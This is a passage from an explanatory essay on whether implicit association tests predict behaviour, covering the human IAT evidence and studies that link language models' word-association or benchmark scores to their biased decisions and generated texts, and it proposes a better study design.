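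A pessimist can reply that asking people directly worked far better than the IAT, on the topic where the 2009 review had found the opposite. Oswald and colleagues had suspected that the self-reports in the older IAT studies were poor. They cited reviews of other research in which self-reported prejudice correlated with behaviour at 0.24 and 0.26, about twice as high as in the IAT studies. The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organisations where people are held accountable for their decisions, a different setting from a game with a stranger's money.

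### The objection to unique prediction

Even the 2.5% is disputed. In a commentary titled *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial [sic] attitudes*, Feraco (2025) objects that two measures of the same attitude can each seem to contribute something unique to predicting behaviour when neither does. He simulated 1,000 people with one underlying attitude that affected their behaviour, and gave them two noisy tests of it, a more accurate one labelled explicit and a less accurate one labelled implicit. When he predicted behaviour from both tests at once, the explicit test had an effect of 0.19 and the implicit test 0.10, both statistically significant.

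This happens because each test corrects some of the other's errors. Two inaccurate thermometers in the same room will predict the heating bill better together than either does alone, even though both measure the same temperature. A structural equation model removes the noise specific to each test, but noise that the tests share can cause the same problem. If all four indirect measures partly reflect how well people handle timed computer tasks, that skill becomes part of the implicit factor and acts as noise in it.

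When Feraco reanalysed the data with an added factor for general racial attitudes, the unique effect of the implicit factor fell to 0.09, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). However, the model in his published code has eight unknowns to estimate from only six numbers, the three variances and three covariances of the original factors. Many other sets of estimates would fit equally well, so the 0.09 must depend on some assumption that is not in his code. His simulation makes the general objection convincing, but his reanalysis does not show that the unique effect is zero.

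Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that two of the four indirect measures were versions of the IAT, and that these two largely defined the implicit factor, perhaps because they share a procedure. The Affect Misattribution Procedure contributed little to that factor, yet it predicted the behavioural tasks slightly better than the race IAT did. In the published model, the implicit and explicit factors correlate at 0.41. If we assume that the IAT and the Affect Misattribution Procedure are equally valid, the correlation rises to about 0.74, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.92. The implicit attitude would then be much less distinct from the explicit one, though the interval still excludes a perfect correlation. The indirect measures probably predict behaviour a little, but it is unclear how much of that prediction comes from attitudes people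 would have reported if asked.

### From embeddings to applications

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores in English and Spanish with bias in two applications built on the same word embeddings, one that worked out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detected hate speech. They found that the scores did not correlate with bias in the applications. Lum, Anthis and colleagues reviewed this and several later comparisons in *Bias in Language Models* (2025), and concluded that measures taken close to a model's internal representations have mostly been poor predictors of bias in applications.

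A likely reason is that developers train an application further on examples of its task. This training can override the distances between embeddings, or leave in place an association that the application never uses. The test also has little in common with the outcome. WEAT compares distances between words, whereas a hate speech detector classifies whole messages, and its errors may depend on which groups appeared in its training examples.

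### GPT-4's word scores and its decisions

Bai and colleagues report a much stronger link for their word test. They had GPT-4 complete the word test and then make a related decision, and used logistic regression to predict whether the decision went against the marginalised group:

log odds of a discriminatory decision = constant + 0.986 × word score

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising e to the power 0.986 gives 2.68, so an increase of one unit in the word score multiplies the odds by 2.68, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 3.4. Bai and colleagues write that the "chance" rises by about 2.68, but the figure applies to odds, and the change in probability depends on the starting point:

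| Probability at a word score of 0 | Odds at 0 | Odds at 1 | Probability at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.68 | 73% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 24.12 | 96% |

One unit on the word score is also a large change, from no lean to a perfectly stereotyped sort. A rise of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only about 1.22, which would raise a probability of 50% to 55%.

The design probably inflates the link between word scores and decisions. Bai and colleagues put both tasks in a single prompt so that they could pair each word score with a decision, much as psychologists pair two scores from one person. But psychologists would not normally let participants see their answers to the first test during the second, whereas GPT-4's word list was still in its context when it made the decision. A model that has just written "Julia" beside "wedding" and "Ben" beside "management" may give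 Julia the wedding workshop simply because that matches the list.

The researchers also wrote each decision to mirror the content of a word test. They acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to realistic settings, and add that tests designed to resemble the eventual decisions should predict them better.

When the two tests are run separately and the scores are averaged over all eight models, the word and decision scores correlate at about −0.10 across the 21 stereotypes in the early version of the study. Much of this is due to the four tests with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab names, where the two scores diverged. Without them, the correlation is about 0.33, which could easily be chance with only 17 stereotypes. These averages answer a different question from the regression because they compare stereotypes instead of single replies. But they are evidence against using the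 word test to decide which stereotypes to worry about, which is close to the use Bai and colleagues recommend.

The team also tested whether embeddings would predict GPT-4's decisions as well as its word scores do. The embeddings predicted them less well, although they agreed to some extent with the word scores, with the correlations of 0.36 by prompt and 0.72 by stereotype described earlier. The comparison was hardly fair to embeddings, since the researchers took them from a different OpenAI model. However, the word test also predicted decisions better in Llama 3 8B, whose embeddings the researchers could read directly. In that model, the embeddings and the word test agreed when averaged by stereotype but not for single prompts.

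This evidence compares replies from the same model, so it cannot show that a model with a high word score discriminates more than a model with a low one, which a company choosing between models needs to know. The same limit applies to studies that find both stereotyped associations and unequal decisions, such as Hofmann and colleagues' work on African American English and Hirsch and colleagues' work on medical appointments. If every model has both, the associations may cause the decisions, but differences in scores between models still might not predict differences in how they treat people.

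### Short benchmarks and longer texts

Lum and colleagues compared models directly, using a short test based on a standard benchmark. The test gives a model an unfinished phrase, such as "accountant is", and records the probability that the next word is male (such as "he") or female (such as "she"). They used 20 occupations in which most workers are men and 20 in which most are women.

The researchers then had the models write longer texts about the same 40 occupations. There were three tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a user persona (a short sketch of an imaginary customer that product designers work from), and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts for each combination of model, job and task, and counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

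They scored both kinds of output in three ways:

neutrality = average over jobs of |share male − share female|

skew = average over jobs of (share male − share female)

stereotype = average over jobs of (share matching the job's majority sex − share not matching)

A model that made every character male would score 1 on neutrality and 1 on skew, but 0 on stereotype, because it would match the majority in half the jobs and contradict it in the other half. A model that always followed the majority would score 1, 0 and 1. The table shows how well the benchmark's ranking of the models agreed with the ranking from each longer task:

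| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. A developer who used the benchmark to find the least biased model would have done no better than by picking at random. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version scored best on neutrality, and it was the least biased in three of nine comparisons, the number expected by chance. Among all seven models, the top scorers were not the least biased in any of nine comparisons. This is also consistent with chance, because random picks from seven models would miss all nine about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent.

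The comparison used only seven of the nine models because the benchmark needs next-word probabilities, which the researchers could not get for GPT-4 and Mixtral. The small number is a serious limitation, because a study of seven models can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.89 or more. The benchmark might therefore have some predictive value that these data could not reveal. The seven models also came from just two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. Lum and colleagues partly address the small sample by comparing 40 occupations within the Llama 2 models, and the link was still weak.

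The longer tasks also predicted each other poorly. Their average rank correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. No single test could predict all three well, because a model that was relatively fair in one was not reliably fair in the others. A low correlation between the benchmark and the stories may therefore arise more because these models have no general level of gender bias to predict than because the benchmark is faulty.

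Unlike the kind of association test Bai and colleagues designed, the benchmark names no pair of groups and asks for no sorting. But it shares its subject, list of jobs and scoring with the longer tasks. If a test this similar to those tasks fails to predict who appears in a bedtime story, we should not assume without evidence that sorting a list of words between Julia and Ben predicts it.

### How closely the test resembles the outcome

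The studies of models differ in how much the test and the outcome have in common:

| Study | Test | Outcome | What they share | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Sorting words between two groups | Assigning roles to two people | Stereotype, choice between two groups and the same prompt | Odds multiplied by 2.68 per unit |
| Lum and colleagues | Next word after a job title | Sex of a character in a longer text | Jobs and scoring | Average rank correlation of 0.12 |
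| Jung and colleagues | Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality | Reference letters and advice | General topic | Negative or weakly positive |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Distances between embeddings | Pronoun resolution and hate speech detection | The embeddings | No correlation |

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Position*, propose a framework called EcoLevels for sorting out results like these. They point out that researchers have no agreed way to choose a bias test, reconcile tests that disagree, or judge when a result will carry over to real users. EcoLevels is meant to help with all three, and draws on the social sciences, where researchers have had similar trouble testing people. Under this approach, Bai and colleagues and Lum and colleagues need not contradict each other. A researcher would first ask what kind of behaviour a test is meant to represent, and expect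 the test to predict that kind better than other kinds.

The human evidence gives this idea some support, since IATs predicted behaviour better in studies where the test corresponded closely to it. But when Kurdi and colleagues had people rate this correspondence, the link with prediction appeared in the main ratings and not in ratings by people who did not know the results. Someone who knows that a test failed to predict an outcome can usually find some difference between the two. The table above has the same weakness, because the results were known before anyone judged the resemblance. EcoLevels can do more than explain away failures if researchers use it to make predictions in advance.

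If a test predicts better the more closely it resembles the outcome, then the better it predicts, the less work it saves. Psychologists use the IAT partly because they cannot watch a manager hire a thousand people. But a developer can measure a model's discrimination directly by having it assess a thousand CVs in an afternoon, changing only the applicants' names. An association test is therefore most useful for decisions that nobody has thought to check. Bai and colleagues recommend it because no one can list every decision a model might make. However, the decisions nobody has thought to check are also the least likely to resemble the test.

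### What a decisive study would need

A better study would run the association test and the decision tasks in separate sessions, with no shared text, so that a model could not copy its earlier answers. The decisions should come from realistic work, such as ranking full CVs or scheduling patients, where the model has more information than a name. Researchers should let the model decline, and record refusals separately.

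Before looking for a link, they should check that the outcomes themselves are consistent. Noise limits how high a correlation can go:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

If the test has a reliability of 0.80 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.30, a perfect underlying correlation would be observed as about 0.49. The behavioural tasks in the human collaboration had weak reliability, and the results for stories and personas in Lum and colleagues' study did not match. These findings suggest that outcome measures need as much attention as tests.

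A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Models from the same family aren't fully independent, so 85 independent models may not exist. Researchers could learn more from fewer models by testing many stereotypes in each and checking whether the stereotypes that are unusually strong in a model's word scores are also unusually strong in its decisions.

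Most models learn from much the same text, so someone who has never tested a particular model can guess that it will give Julia the wedding workshop. A word score is therefore informative about that model only if it predicts the model's decisions better than other models' average decisions do. It should also predict them better than direct questions, which the human collaboration found to be the stronger predictor.

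Finally, the researchers should publish their predictions before collecting any decisions. People who have not seen the results should rate how closely each test resembles each outcome, and the researchers should predict how quickly the correlation between scores and decisions will fall as the resemblance decreases. Developers would have good reason to use word scores as an early warning if the scores still predict decisions on tasks that the raters consider very different from word sorting. If the scores predict decisions only on near copies of the test, developers would do better to test the model on the task itself.
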